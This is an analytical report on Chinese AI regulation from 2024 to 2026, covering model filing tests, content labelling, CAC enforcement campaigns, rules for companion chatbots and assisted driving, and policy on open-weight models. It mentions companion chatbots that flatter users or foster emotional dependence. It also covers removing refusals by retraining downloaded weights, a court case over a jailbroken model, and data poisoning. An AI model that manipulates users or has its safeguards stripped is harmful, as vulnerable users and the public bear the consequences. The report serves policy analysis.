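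There is no good estimate of what compliance costs. Much of the work is in the training data, which developers have to filter, trace to its source and check for personal information and copyright. In April 2024 Alibaba asked for looser control of training data and suggested more limits on output instead, but TC260 kept the pass marks for data in the final standard. An anonymous technology worker quoted by Bit Wise argued that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

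TC260 did relax other requirements. Its 2024 document had already made it easier to train on users' conversations, by letting users opt out instead of requiring their permission in advance, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes. The final standard also dropped three demands from that document:

- Developers who build on another company's model had to choose one that was already on the CAC's list.
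- Developers had to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure.
- Providers had to act, for instance by suspending service, when a user entered banned material three times in a row or five times in a day. They now set their own limits.

TC260 added rules for models that run on a phone or other device. These models must have a built-in keyword filter that updates when the device goes online, and they must keep logs that the provider can collect.

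The approval process mainly burdens consumer products. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may prefer to sell to businesses or launch abroad first while they wait for approval. Chinese developers have still put more than a thousand services through the process, and several cities pay them for doing so. Complying with the content rules takes time and effort, but the rules haven't stopped the industry from growing.

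### Labels and the amended Cybersecurity Law

The Interim Measures already required labels on AI-generated images and video. In March 2025, the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued much more detailed labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must now add a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text, a spoken notice or a mark on an image, and a second label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code.

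Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, tell users that the content is AI-made. If they find no label but detect other traces of AI, they must mark the content as suspected AI material. People who post AI-made content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A provider may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but must then keep records for at least six months.

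A mandatory national standard sets the format of the labels, so they have a firmer legal basis than the chatbot tests, which follow a recommended standard. The labels should help against fraud, fake news and forged pictures, which can do harm without any political message, but they don't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

The amended Cybersecurity Law could matter more in the long run. Article 20, its new article on AI, created no test for developers, but CAC officials could cite it as a legal ground for adding dangerous capabilities to the filing test. The Interim Measures list the Cybersecurity Law first among the statutes they are based on, and the law now covers the monitoring of AI risks. A company might object, however, that Article 20 places duties only on the state.

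## Enforcement against AI services, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the CAC and its local offices have enforced the rules on filing, labels and content through orders to individual companies and through Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, in which platforms delete millions of posts over a few months. Most of the published cases concern missing filings or labels, pornography, impersonation, invented news or careless handling of personal data. In the published cases, officials never stopped a service because its model had a dangerous capability. They made some small operators shut down the services they were selling, but usually ordered large developers to fix the fault.

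### Resellers of ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but small operators have sold access to it through their own websites. In mid-2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch publicly named one of them, the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites. Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the studio had provided ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment". Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to cut off access immediately, but Feng mentions no fine. The authorities punished several other website operators for similar offences in the first half of that year. OpenAI also planned to block software connections from China from 9 July, which would cut off the resellers' supply.

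In this case officials kept a frontier model away from users, but the offence was skipping an assessment that mainly tests content. The studio could have offered a filed Chinese model instead.

### The 2025 campaign and the September cases

In late April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. The first phase targeted illegal AI applications and missing labels, and the second targeted people who used AI for impersonation, rumours or pornography, according to China Daily (2025). By June, regulators had removed over 960,000 pieces of content, shut nearly 3,700 accounts and "processed" more than 3,500 AI products, as MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reported.

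Shanghai's regulator told platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili to remove tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised copies of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. According to Shanghai's figures, reported by the technology news site TechNode, the platforms took down more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, and over 1,400 accounts received penalties. Only three services faced penalties for failing to meet the registration requirements, while 82 models and 87 applications in the city had registered. TechNode does not report what the penalties were.

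On 16 September 2025 the CAC published ten model cases from its local offices. Most had little to do with AI. They included a defaced website, a data leak at a medical laboratory and an app that collected too much personal information (Xinhua, 2025), as well as vending machines that illegally processed images of people's faces (MLex, *China flags sensitive personal data, AI violations in latest enforcement push*, 2025). One AI case involved a Zhejiang technology company and the safety assessment that China requires for "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar material (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*).

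The police penalised another AI company that month for handling sensitive personal data without an impact assessment, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The assessment covers privacy risks and does not test for dangerous capabilities.

### ByteDance's missing labels

The labelling rules of September 2025 gave officials much more to enforce. In February 2026, they announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Most of the penalised accounts had posted invented stories or impersonated public figures.

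On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three services run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for failing to label AI-made material properly. The services were the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the chat app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. TechNode reported that the CAC found they had broken the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures on generative AI and the labelling measures.

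The CAC had local offices carry out the action, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026). The offices summoned the services, ordered corrections and issued warnings. They also penalised the individuals responsible, but Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details. A CAC official told platforms that there was no room for compromise on labels, but the announced penalties were mild and included no fines or suspensions.

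Enforcement afterwards fell mainly on users again. The authorities removed over 98,000 accounts for unlabelled AI content, according to the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a May entry in its AI incidents database. By September the CAC was listing ByteDance's chatbot Doubao among the services that had tightened their controls.

### The campaign of 2026

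Two days after the ByteDance announcement, the CAC launched a four-month campaign against "chaos" in AI applications. The launch notice, in the English version from GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, sets seven targets for each of two phases. Phase one dealt with AI services and the technology behind them:

- models that need filing but don't have it
- weak filters, including models with "deviations in value orientation"
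- training data that is illegal, unauthorised or of poor quality
- data poisoning, such as planting false material for chatbots to repeat
- missing labels, and tools that remove them
- AI used for illegal activities, including cyberattacks
- open-source communities that don't vet what people upload or act on "high-risk" datasets and models

Phase two dealt with content, covering distorted versions of classic literature, false information (including political rumours), impersonation, violent or vulgar material, harm to minors, networks of fake accounts, and apps for uses such as adult chat and AI fortune-telling. The CAC also opened a complaints portal with 14 categories that match these targets, according to a Guangming Daily report on Sina.

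Of the items on the notice's list, cyberattacks and high-risk open-source models come closest to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. But the notice doesn't define "high-risk" or mention weapons or loss of control, and the rest of the list suggests that officials were mainly thinking of harmful content and data.

The CAC reported on phase one in July and on phase two in September. The table lists its totals alongside those of 2025 and Shanghai's share. All figures are rounded.

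| Report | Items of content | Accounts | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, phase one, all China | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| 2025, Shanghai | 820,000 | 1,400 | 2,700 agents |
| 2026, phase one, all China | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| 2026, 13 May to 26 June, Shanghai | 4.87 million | 18,000 | 14,000 agents |
| 2026, September report, all China | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 websites and apps |

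### What the totals count

The CAC's July statement describes the 14,000 AI products of phase one as websites, apps and agents, so they were almost certainly not 14,000 AI models. Shanghai alone took more than 14,000 agents offline, according to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026). If Shanghai and the CAC counted the same way, agents on Shanghai's platforms made up nearly the whole national figure. The agents in the CAC's later examples have cover pictures, profiles and dialogue, so they are probably simple chat characters that someone set up on another company's platform. A platform can delete thousands of these without changing the model that runs them.

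The CAC also used a vaguer verb than some translations suggest. In Chinese, it said it had "dealt with" (*chuzhi*) the 14,000 products, which could mean anything from correcting them to shutting them down. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (Wang, 2026), a report for a state-run German-language portal, describes them as removed from the internet. Some certainly were, but the Chinese statement doesn't give the number.

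The period the September figures cover is also unclear. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), a report in the Yangcheng Evening News app, gives 5.61 million items as the total since the campaign began, but the CAC had already reported over 6 million in July. Unless the CAC withdrew some of those, the new figure must cover phase two alone, which also fits its place in the CAC's September statement. The whole campaign would then have removed more than 11.6 million items and dealt with about 75,000 accounts, some of them perhaps twice.

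The same news report makes the campaign sound tougher on large companies than the official text does. According to the report, regulators in Guangdong summoned the main platforms together, whereas the CAC mentions a work meeting and orders to correct particular apps. In the report, regulators also pressed Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie to inspect themselves. The CAC credits these four with strict checks on training data and output, and mentions no order against them. In both accounts, the chatbots stayed online.

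Platforms seem to have done most of the deleting themselves. Shanghai's regulator directed 17 of them to carry out internal reviews, and the national statements praise companies for better filters and larger databases of known violations. An "item" is therefore usually a post, picture or video that a platform took down, and officials probably never saw most of these items.

The increase from 960,000 items in 2025 to 6 million in 2026 may be due as much to growth in AI material as to stricter enforcement. People in China made more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

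The CAC doesn't break its totals down by offence. Unfiled models were the first target of phase one, but the July statement does not give the number regulators found. It also does not name the nine open-source datasets that were taken down or explain why. Their removal matters because developers train models on such data. A dataset full of pornography, banned political texts or pirated books would break the rules. One with instructions for making pathogens might count as "high-risk", but nothing in the statement indicates that this was the reason. The totals include no open-source models.

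### The published cases by ground

The individual cases are more informative than the totals, but they may not be typical because the CAC chose them as warnings to others. This table covers the cases from 2024 to September 2026.

| Ground | Published cases | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | None | |
| Missing filing or assessment | Chongqing studio, 2024; three Shanghai services and a Zhejiang company, 2025 | Access cut off in Chongqing; unspecified penalties in Shanghai |
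| Pornography | Founder of the AI service Alien Chat; sexual chat characters on four platforms, 2026 | Prosecution of the founder; penalties for platforms that refuse to correct |
| Fraud and impersonation | Over 11,000 accounts, 2025; four sample accounts, 2026 | Action against the accounts |
| False information | Four sample accounts and several police cases, 2026 | Action against the accounts; mostly administrative penalties in the police cases |
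| Minors | Four sample accounts, 2026 | Action against the accounts |
| Labels | Three ByteDance services and two large groups of accounts, 2026 | Orders and warnings for ByteDance; penalties or removal for accounts |
| Personal data and network security | Most of the ten cases of September 2025 | Not in Xinhua's report |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks | None | |

The September 2026 statement gives the clearest picture of whom the CAC punishes. Its examples are 23 social media accounts and four websites or platforms, none of which belongs to a developer of a leading model. The accounts posted content such as fake rescue scenes, celebrities kissing, and cartoons that were cruel to children. Four used AI to rewrite classics such as *Journey to the West*, making famous figures act out of character to attract clicks. Three promoted software that runs fake accounts. The four websites or platforms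 hosted agents with obscene material.

Of the grounds for enforcement, impersonation has the most obvious victims. In November 2025 the CAC reported action against more than 11,000 accounts that had imitated public figures, often to sell goods in livestreams (Jiang, 2025, *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*). Such enforcement benefits ordinary consumers, whether or not they support the Party.

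Enforcement also benefits companies. In August 2026 the police published 14 cases of online rumours about businesses, several of them involving AI. Two men made fake videos of car crashes. A third claimed that a carmaker's real video of a drifting car was AI-generated, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026). Most of those involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges.

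The authorities are paying more attention to children. In July 2026, while the main campaign was still running, they began another four-month drive against harmful AI content aimed at minors. OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026) lists "toxic" animations, unsuitable AI characters and recommendation algorithms among the drive's targets.

The CAC came closest to acting on a dangerous capability in one clause of its July statement, which credited MiniMax, a Shanghai model developer, with promptly detecting and blocking users who try to write viruses or phishing software with its AI. The filter guards against a real danger, but MiniMax installed it, and the CAC was praising the company for good behaviour. The statement mentions no developer penalised for lacking such a filter, although cyberattacks were on the list of targets.

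### Penalties, and why large developers stay open

Officials have several tools, and they often use more than one at once:

1. A summons (*yuetan*) calls company representatives to a meeting, where officials explain the fault and what they expect. It has no direct cost, but everyone in the room knows what may follow.
2. A rectification order requires the company to correct the fault.
3. A warning is a formal penalty. Officials can also penalise the managers responsible, as they did at ByteDance.
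4. Delisting removes an app from app stores, so new users can't easily get it.
5. A fine can reach 10 million yuan in the gravest cases.
6. Closure ends the service.

Prosecution is a separate process handled by the police and courts. Alien Chat's founder faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content the service generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

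It is hard to establish how large the fines were, because the CAC published no amount for ByteDance or for anyone in the 2026 campaign. Even the legal maximum would hardly affect a company of ByteDance's size. A summons or the threat of delisting is probably a stronger deterrent.

Large developers usually avoid closure because they comply with regulators' orders. In its September statement, the CAC reserves warnings, fines, delisting and closure for platforms that refuse to correct their faults. A company with thousands of engineers can add a missing label quickly and has a strong incentive to do so. The Chongqing studio had no similar way to comply, because it could not realistically have filed OpenAI's model on OpenAI's behalf.

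The regulators also depend on the large companies. Huawei's app store now checks whether generative AI apps have completed filing, and the big social media platforms find and delete most of the banned material. If the CAC closed these companies, it would lose some of its best help with enforcement. It also wants the industry to grow, and both of its 2026 reports end with hopes for AI's healthy development.

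Perfect compliance is out of reach, at least for labels. The newsletter ocpl, in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, argues that regulators police whether violations stay "within a tolerable range", and that recurring campaigns deter violations in a way written rules can't. The ByteDance case fits this argument well. The CAC made an example of a famous company, then launched a campaign that every other company had to take seriously.

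Chambers warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those that have many users or produce illegal content. A developer with a popular, unfiled chatbot would therefore be taking a much greater risk than one whose filed chatbot sometimes produces illegal content.

### Missing political cases

Officials still care about politics. The 2026 launch notice names political rumours and models with the wrong values as targets, although none of the CAC's published examples concerns criticism of the Party or its leaders. The rewritten classics come closest, since officials treat traditional culture as a matter of ideology.

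Officials may not publish cases in which they punished a developer for a chatbot's political answer, because explaining the punishment would mean hinting at the answer, and a private call to the developer would work just as well. There may also be fewer such cases to punish because the filing test catches many problems before launch. Outsiders can't check either explanation, partly because the CAC masks account names in the cases it does publish.

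The same secrecy could hide action against a dangerous model. Officials might, for example, have privately asked a developer to delay a release. But unpublished enforcement is less likely here than on political content, where officials have binding rules and very likely enforce them in private. They have no comparable rules on help with biological weapons or on loss of control, so they have little to enforce.

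## Rules against non-political harms: companion chatbots and assisted driving

China restrains AI to protect people's health and lives, not only for political reasons. Since July 2026, companies may not offer children an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, and companion chatbots for adults must respond to signs of addiction or suicide. In April 2025, regulators told carmakers to stop calling driver assistance "autonomous driving" and to get approval before testing new versions on customers' cars. Neither set of rules is mainly about politics, but in both cases people had already died and regulators could identify a particular kind of product.

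### The companion measures

The CAC published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services on 27 December 2025. It issued the final version on 10 April 2026 with the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator. The measures took effect on 15 July and bind companies.

They cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public "continuous emotional interaction", in the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. Providers have these main duties:

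- They may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or damage their real relationships.
- If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, they must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.
- They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services.
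- They must provide a "minor mode" with time limits, and let parents block characters and restrict spending.
- They must remind users of all ages to watch the time after two hours of continuous use.
- When a user asks to leave, they must stop promptly instead of prolonging the conversation.

A provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office when the service launches, when it undergoes major technical changes, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment includes crisis response, training data, hours of use and users' ages. It has no separate category for emotional dependence, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out, although that is the main harm the measures address.

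Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major *anquan* risk in its service to take steps such as restricting functions or stopping the service. The measures don't define these risks, and the provider makes the first judgement. The duty is binding, but it applies only to companion chatbots, and the chatbot filing test has no equivalent.

The measures also have political clauses. Their list of banned content opens with national security threats and subversion, and training data must fit core socialist values. But public chatbots already had to follow similar rules, so the CAC did not need new measures to enforce them.

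### What changed after the draft

The table compares the CAC's Chinese draft with the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Only continuous emotional interaction, with named exemptions |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider takes "necessary" measures |
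| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Training on users' chats | Only with separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Major risks | Restrict or cut off the user at risk, and report to the authorities | Restrict or stop the risky service, and keep records |
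| Fines | None beyond those in other laws | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty |

The clause on training data would have burdened developers most. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, nearly all of them relied on the existing opt-out, and a consent rule would have made users' conversations almost impossible to get. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, called the clause a prime candidate for softening, and the CAC did soften it.

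Some changes were made for reasons other than industry pressure. Having staff take over conversations about suicide would have been hard to organise and might also have been harmful. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that the sudden arrival of another person in a seemingly private chat could make the crisis worse. Geopolitechs had also criticised parents' right to have a teenager's whole chat history deleted, and the final text omits this right.

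The final text is stricter overall for children. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, another issue of Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, concludes that the CAC strengthened child protection but dropped requirements that would have been hard to meet at scale.

The draft also included a promise to prevent "abuse and loss of control", which was replaced in the final text by the usual formula about development and security. "Loss of control" probably referred to services becoming hard to manage, not AI escaping its operators, so the change is weak evidence of official views on catastrophic risk.

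It is still unclear which services the measures cover, because a study assistant can gradually become a confidant. TC260 has called for proposals for a standard to go with the measures. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, has suggested that a conversation should count as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: the AI actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it has a "structured empathetic style". Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) object that the measures define vulnerable users too narrowly, and would add mental condition to the criteria for vulnerability.

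### Companies remove their AI characters

The companies behind the largest chatbots withdrew more than the measures required. Tencent removed custom characters from Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. Alibaba did the same with Qwen on 10 July and ByteDance with Doubao on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, Just Security reports, though only some of them used these characters.

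*'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, lost an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. The measures allow adults to have virtual partners, so her loss resulted from a company's choice. Siu, Osawa and Yang describe how An Xu, a 15-year-old in Shanghai who used a Doubao companion to ease her loneliness, dreaded being cut off from it. In her case, the ban on intimate relationships with minors may have left the company no choice.

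ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. In minor mode, Maoxiang offers only four characters, all teachers or tutors. But a child can avoid this mode by registering with an adult's phone or identity number. Smaller companion apps also kept running, so some users may have moved to services with weaker safeguards.

### Why the CAC acted

When the CAC wrote its draft, Chinese policy circles were discussing American cases, particularly that of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the platform Character.AI. No death in China had received comparable publicity, according to Singer and Sheehan. Li Qiangzhi, an official at CAICT, cited the lawsuits against Character.AI and Italy's penalties against the companion app Replika in an official commentary on the draft.

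AI use also raised concerns within China. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20 percent tended to rely on AI rather than think for themselves. In March 2026, the City News Service opinion piece *Soft Porn-spewing Chatbots Need to Shut Up* accused companion apps of using morally dubious stories to attract customers, including minors. The CAC could also draw on older rules limiting how long children may play video games.

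Some users suspect that the government's real motive is to increase births. One woman told Fu that the government bans any app that keeps women from having children in real life. China does want more births, but the measures leave adults free to have AI partners, which would be strange if births were the main concern. The government also continues to promote the industry. Li Qiangzhi pointed out that the AI Plus opinions explicitly call for more companion apps.

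### Prison sentences for the makers of Alien Chat

Chinese prosecutors had used ordinary criminal law against a companion app well before the CAC wrote its measures. Two developers launched the app, Alien Chat, in 2023 using a foreign AI model. Police detained them in April 2024, when it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid. A Shanghai court examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of them, or 29 percent, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026).

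In September 2025 the court sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. They appealed, and a higher court adjourned the hearing in January 2026 to get expert opinions on the technology. MLex's *China's first AI obscenity case tests criminal liability of companionship chat developers* (2026) describes the case as a test of how far developers are liable under existing law. The appeal was still open in April, according to *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026).

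In a later case in Zhejiang, a court sentenced six people for producing and selling obscene content with an AI model they had manipulated to get around its safety controls, according to OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI* (2026). Their system had generated hundreds of thousands of images.

Prison is a far stronger deterrent than the companion measures' maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about US$30,000. But in both cases the courts punished people for content that already existed. Prosecutors would have much less basis for a case against a developer whose model could do great harm but has not yet done any.

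### Assisted driving after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 kilometres per hour with its driver-assistance system on when the system detected a construction barrier and warned the driver. The driver took over and slowed to 97 kilometres per hour but hit the barrier seconds later, according to Xiaomi's account in Yicai Global's *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*. The car caught fire and all three people inside died.

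At a closed-door meeting on 16 April, MIIT told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers not to use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to a transcript that Reuters saw (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans ‘smart, autonomous’ driving terms from car ads*, 2025). Most systems on the Chinese market are "level 2" or slightly above, which means the driver has to stay alert and in charge, so a name that suggests otherwise can itself be dangerous.

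MIIT also requires carmakers to get its approval before they test assisted-driving features on cars already delivered or send those cars new driving software (ETSC, *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems*, 2025). It has banned features that let owners remotely park or summon a car with nobody inside, according to newmobility.news' *China drastically tightens screws on autonomous driving* (2025).

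Two days before the meeting, the police had warned that companies that mislead buyers about assisted driving could face fines of five to ten times the cost of the advertisement, and their executives up to two years in prison, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash* (2025).

MIIT acted without waiting for proof that the software was at fault. At the time, officials had not blamed Xiaomi for the crash, as Zhang (2025) noted in TMTPost. The ministry changed how the whole industry tests its products within three weeks, although it built on software-update requirements it had published in February, before the crash.

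More permanent rules took longer. In July 2025 regulators were finalising safety requirements for systems that check whether drivers are alert and able to retake control quickly, according to Profit's *China drafts new rules after assisted-driving system crash* (2025). They were still encouraging companies to develop assisted driving. After the March crash they also began drafting rules for door handles. In October, bystanders could not open the doors of another burning SU7, and the driver died. Bloomberg Government's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025) reported that analysts expected the second accident to strengthen the case for the door-handle rules.

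### Acting before anyone is hurt

A few American cases helped persuade the CAC to act on companion chatbots, which suggests that victims need not be Chinese to prompt Chinese rules. A serious AI accident abroad could therefore lead to rules in China even if it fell far short of a catastrophe. A warning based only on laboratory tests, with no victims, would probably have less effect.

Public anger also depends on people seeing the danger. After the Xiaomi crash, anyone with a similar car had reason to worry, whereas a model that could help someone make a pathogen looks like any other chatbot to most of its users. Content controls can weaken public pressure further. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the CAC publicised action against accounts it accused of smearing carmakers and, among other faults, persistently sensationalising incidents in the car industry. Some of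 these accounts may have spread lies, but officials also find it harder to ignore accidents that people keep talking about.

ByteDance could easily remove companion characters from Doubao and leave the rest of the chatbot running. One industry estimate put the companion market at 50 billion yuan in 2025, about 4 percent of CAICT's figure for the whole AI industry, if the two are comparable. A developer can also train a model to refuse questions about weapons, but skills such as planning and programming are harder to restrict because they are useful for almost everything, including escaping human control. Regulators who wanted to limit those skills might have to restrict the whole model, along with the factory and office applications that the state is promoting.

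Chinese regulators can still act before harm occurs when they understand what might go wrong. MIIT had its software-update requirements ready before the Xiaomi crash, and companion services need a safety assessment at launch.

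## Open-weight models: state support after DeepSeek-R1 and the export controls proposed in 2026

Chinese companies publish many of their best AI models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters. The government has encouraged this since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. In October 2026 it proposed adding large models to the technologies whose export it controls. Under the draft, companies could still offer their models abroad through apps and would get an automatic licence to publish the weights. Officials gave several reasons for the controls, including cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Most of the details fit a simpler aim: to keep valuable technology and sensitive data out of foreign hands.

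### Why published weights are hard to control

A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers usually has two layers of protection. Software around the model, such as a keyword filter, blocks banned questions and answers, and the developer has also trained the model itself to refuse some requests. People who download the weights don't receive the surrounding software, and they can remove much of the trained refusal behavior by training the model a little further. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions that are taboo in China. The same method can remove refusals about weapons or malicious software.

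The developer also can't take the weights back. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, points out that once people have copied and changed the files, neither the company nor a regulator can see where they went. If officials find a dangerous fault in an ordinary chatbot, they can order the company to switch it off, but with an open-weight model their last good chance to act is before the release.

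The Chinese government screens chatbots for political content, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks officials are confident that they can cope with uncensored versions of open-weight models. A dissident with such a model would have trouble spreading its output, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. Running the strongest models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars in hardware. A company that offers a modified model to the mainland public has to file it with the CAC, as it would any other model.

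These defences work against political content because they control its distribution inside China. They do much less against catastrophic misuse, because someone who uses an altered Chinese model to make a pathogen doesn't need an audience and can do it in a country where the CAC has no power.

### How DeepSeek-R1 became a national success

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Its licence let anyone use and modify it. DeepSeek's funding had come from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng had also started, not from a state programme.

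On the day of the release, Liang attended a symposium where Premier Li Qiang collected opinions on the government's annual work report. On 17 February he and other entrepreneurs met Xi Jinping in Beijing. His attendance at both meetings showed officials across the country that the leadership approved of DeepSeek, although neither meeting was about open weights and Xi's was mainly meant to reassure private business.

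Local governments began installing R1 within weeks of its release. Shenzhen's Futian district presented 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's technology, which helped officials with tasks such as processing documents. Because the weights were public, a district could run the model on its own computers and keep its data there.

The government supported openness before R1. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the 2017 development plan, whose drafters were thinking of shared software in general. The AI Plus opinions of August 2025 support open-source development, and Xi repeated the phrase in a speech in July 2026. Some cities also provide funding, such as Beijing's compute vouchers for open-source projects, but the sums are trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model.

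The state therefore endorsed a practice that companies had already chosen. None of these documents requires developers to publish their weights, and some large developers don't publish theirs.

### What companies and the state gain

Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is an example of the commercial motive. Its flagship model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, has said that R1 changed the minds of Zhipu's leaders, because they saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from its API. Cheung and Wang quote him as saying that Zhipu also had to be open to enter the American market, because Americans would not trust an API run by a Chinese company.

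Webster adds that Chinese start-ups are short of chips. A company that has to choose between serving users and training its next model can publish its current model's weights and let others pay to run it. Publishing the weights also attracts investors and talented staff.

Companies that already have many users have less to gain from releasing their models' weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release the weights in full, while managers cared more about API revenue. Beijing is probably not directing these decisions, since two of the country's largest technology companies keep such important models closed.

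The state has its own reasons to like the result, and Cheung and Wang describe several:

- China has far less computing power than the United States. Liang reportedly told investors in May 2026 that it had only 5 percent as much, which put it two years behind. When foreign developers improve a Chinese model, they make up for a little of this.
- Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. This matters because, by Liang's estimate, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.
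- Government offices, banks and the military can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.
- Poorer countries get capable models cheaply. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects them to adopt Chinese technical standards along the way.

The last of these hopes has some basis. In 2025, people downloaded more Chinese open models than American ones for the first time. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. It is less clear that any of these users have also accepted Chinese rules, since an open licence lets them ignore the maker's views about governance.

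Companies seem to have released the weights mainly for commercial reasons, with officials allowing it because open releases served the state's aims. This matters for safety because a company can close its next model if openness stops making money, as Alibaba did with one of its best models, without any change in government policy. Officials who want to stop an open release for safety reasons have to give up the benefits they see in openness.

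### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In blind tests by developers, it ranked first on a leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model. On 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, Moonshot uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

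Eleven days passed between the announcement and the upload, so officials knew the weights were coming. They were already discussing export limits with other companies. If they thought the release was dangerous, they had time to call Moonshot, whose shareholders included a state-linked fund.

Cheung and Wang do not say whether any authority reviewed K3 before its release. The rules at the time did not clearly require a review. The Interim Measures have no separate procedure for publishing weights, and the export catalogue did not yet list large models. Moonshot would have to file a public chatbot based on K3, but the filing test does not cover dangerous capabilities. If officials examined K3 for such capabilities, they probably did so informally.

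Webster reasons that the Chinese government can certainly stop a company from releasing weights, by law or otherwise, and concludes that officials did not consider K3 or two other recent open models, DeepSeek V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, unacceptable risks. This is a fair inference if someone in the government judged the risk. But China has no agency in charge of such judgements, so it is also possible that nobody did. In that case, officials accepted the risk by default, and the releases are weaker evidence of how much risk they are willing to take.

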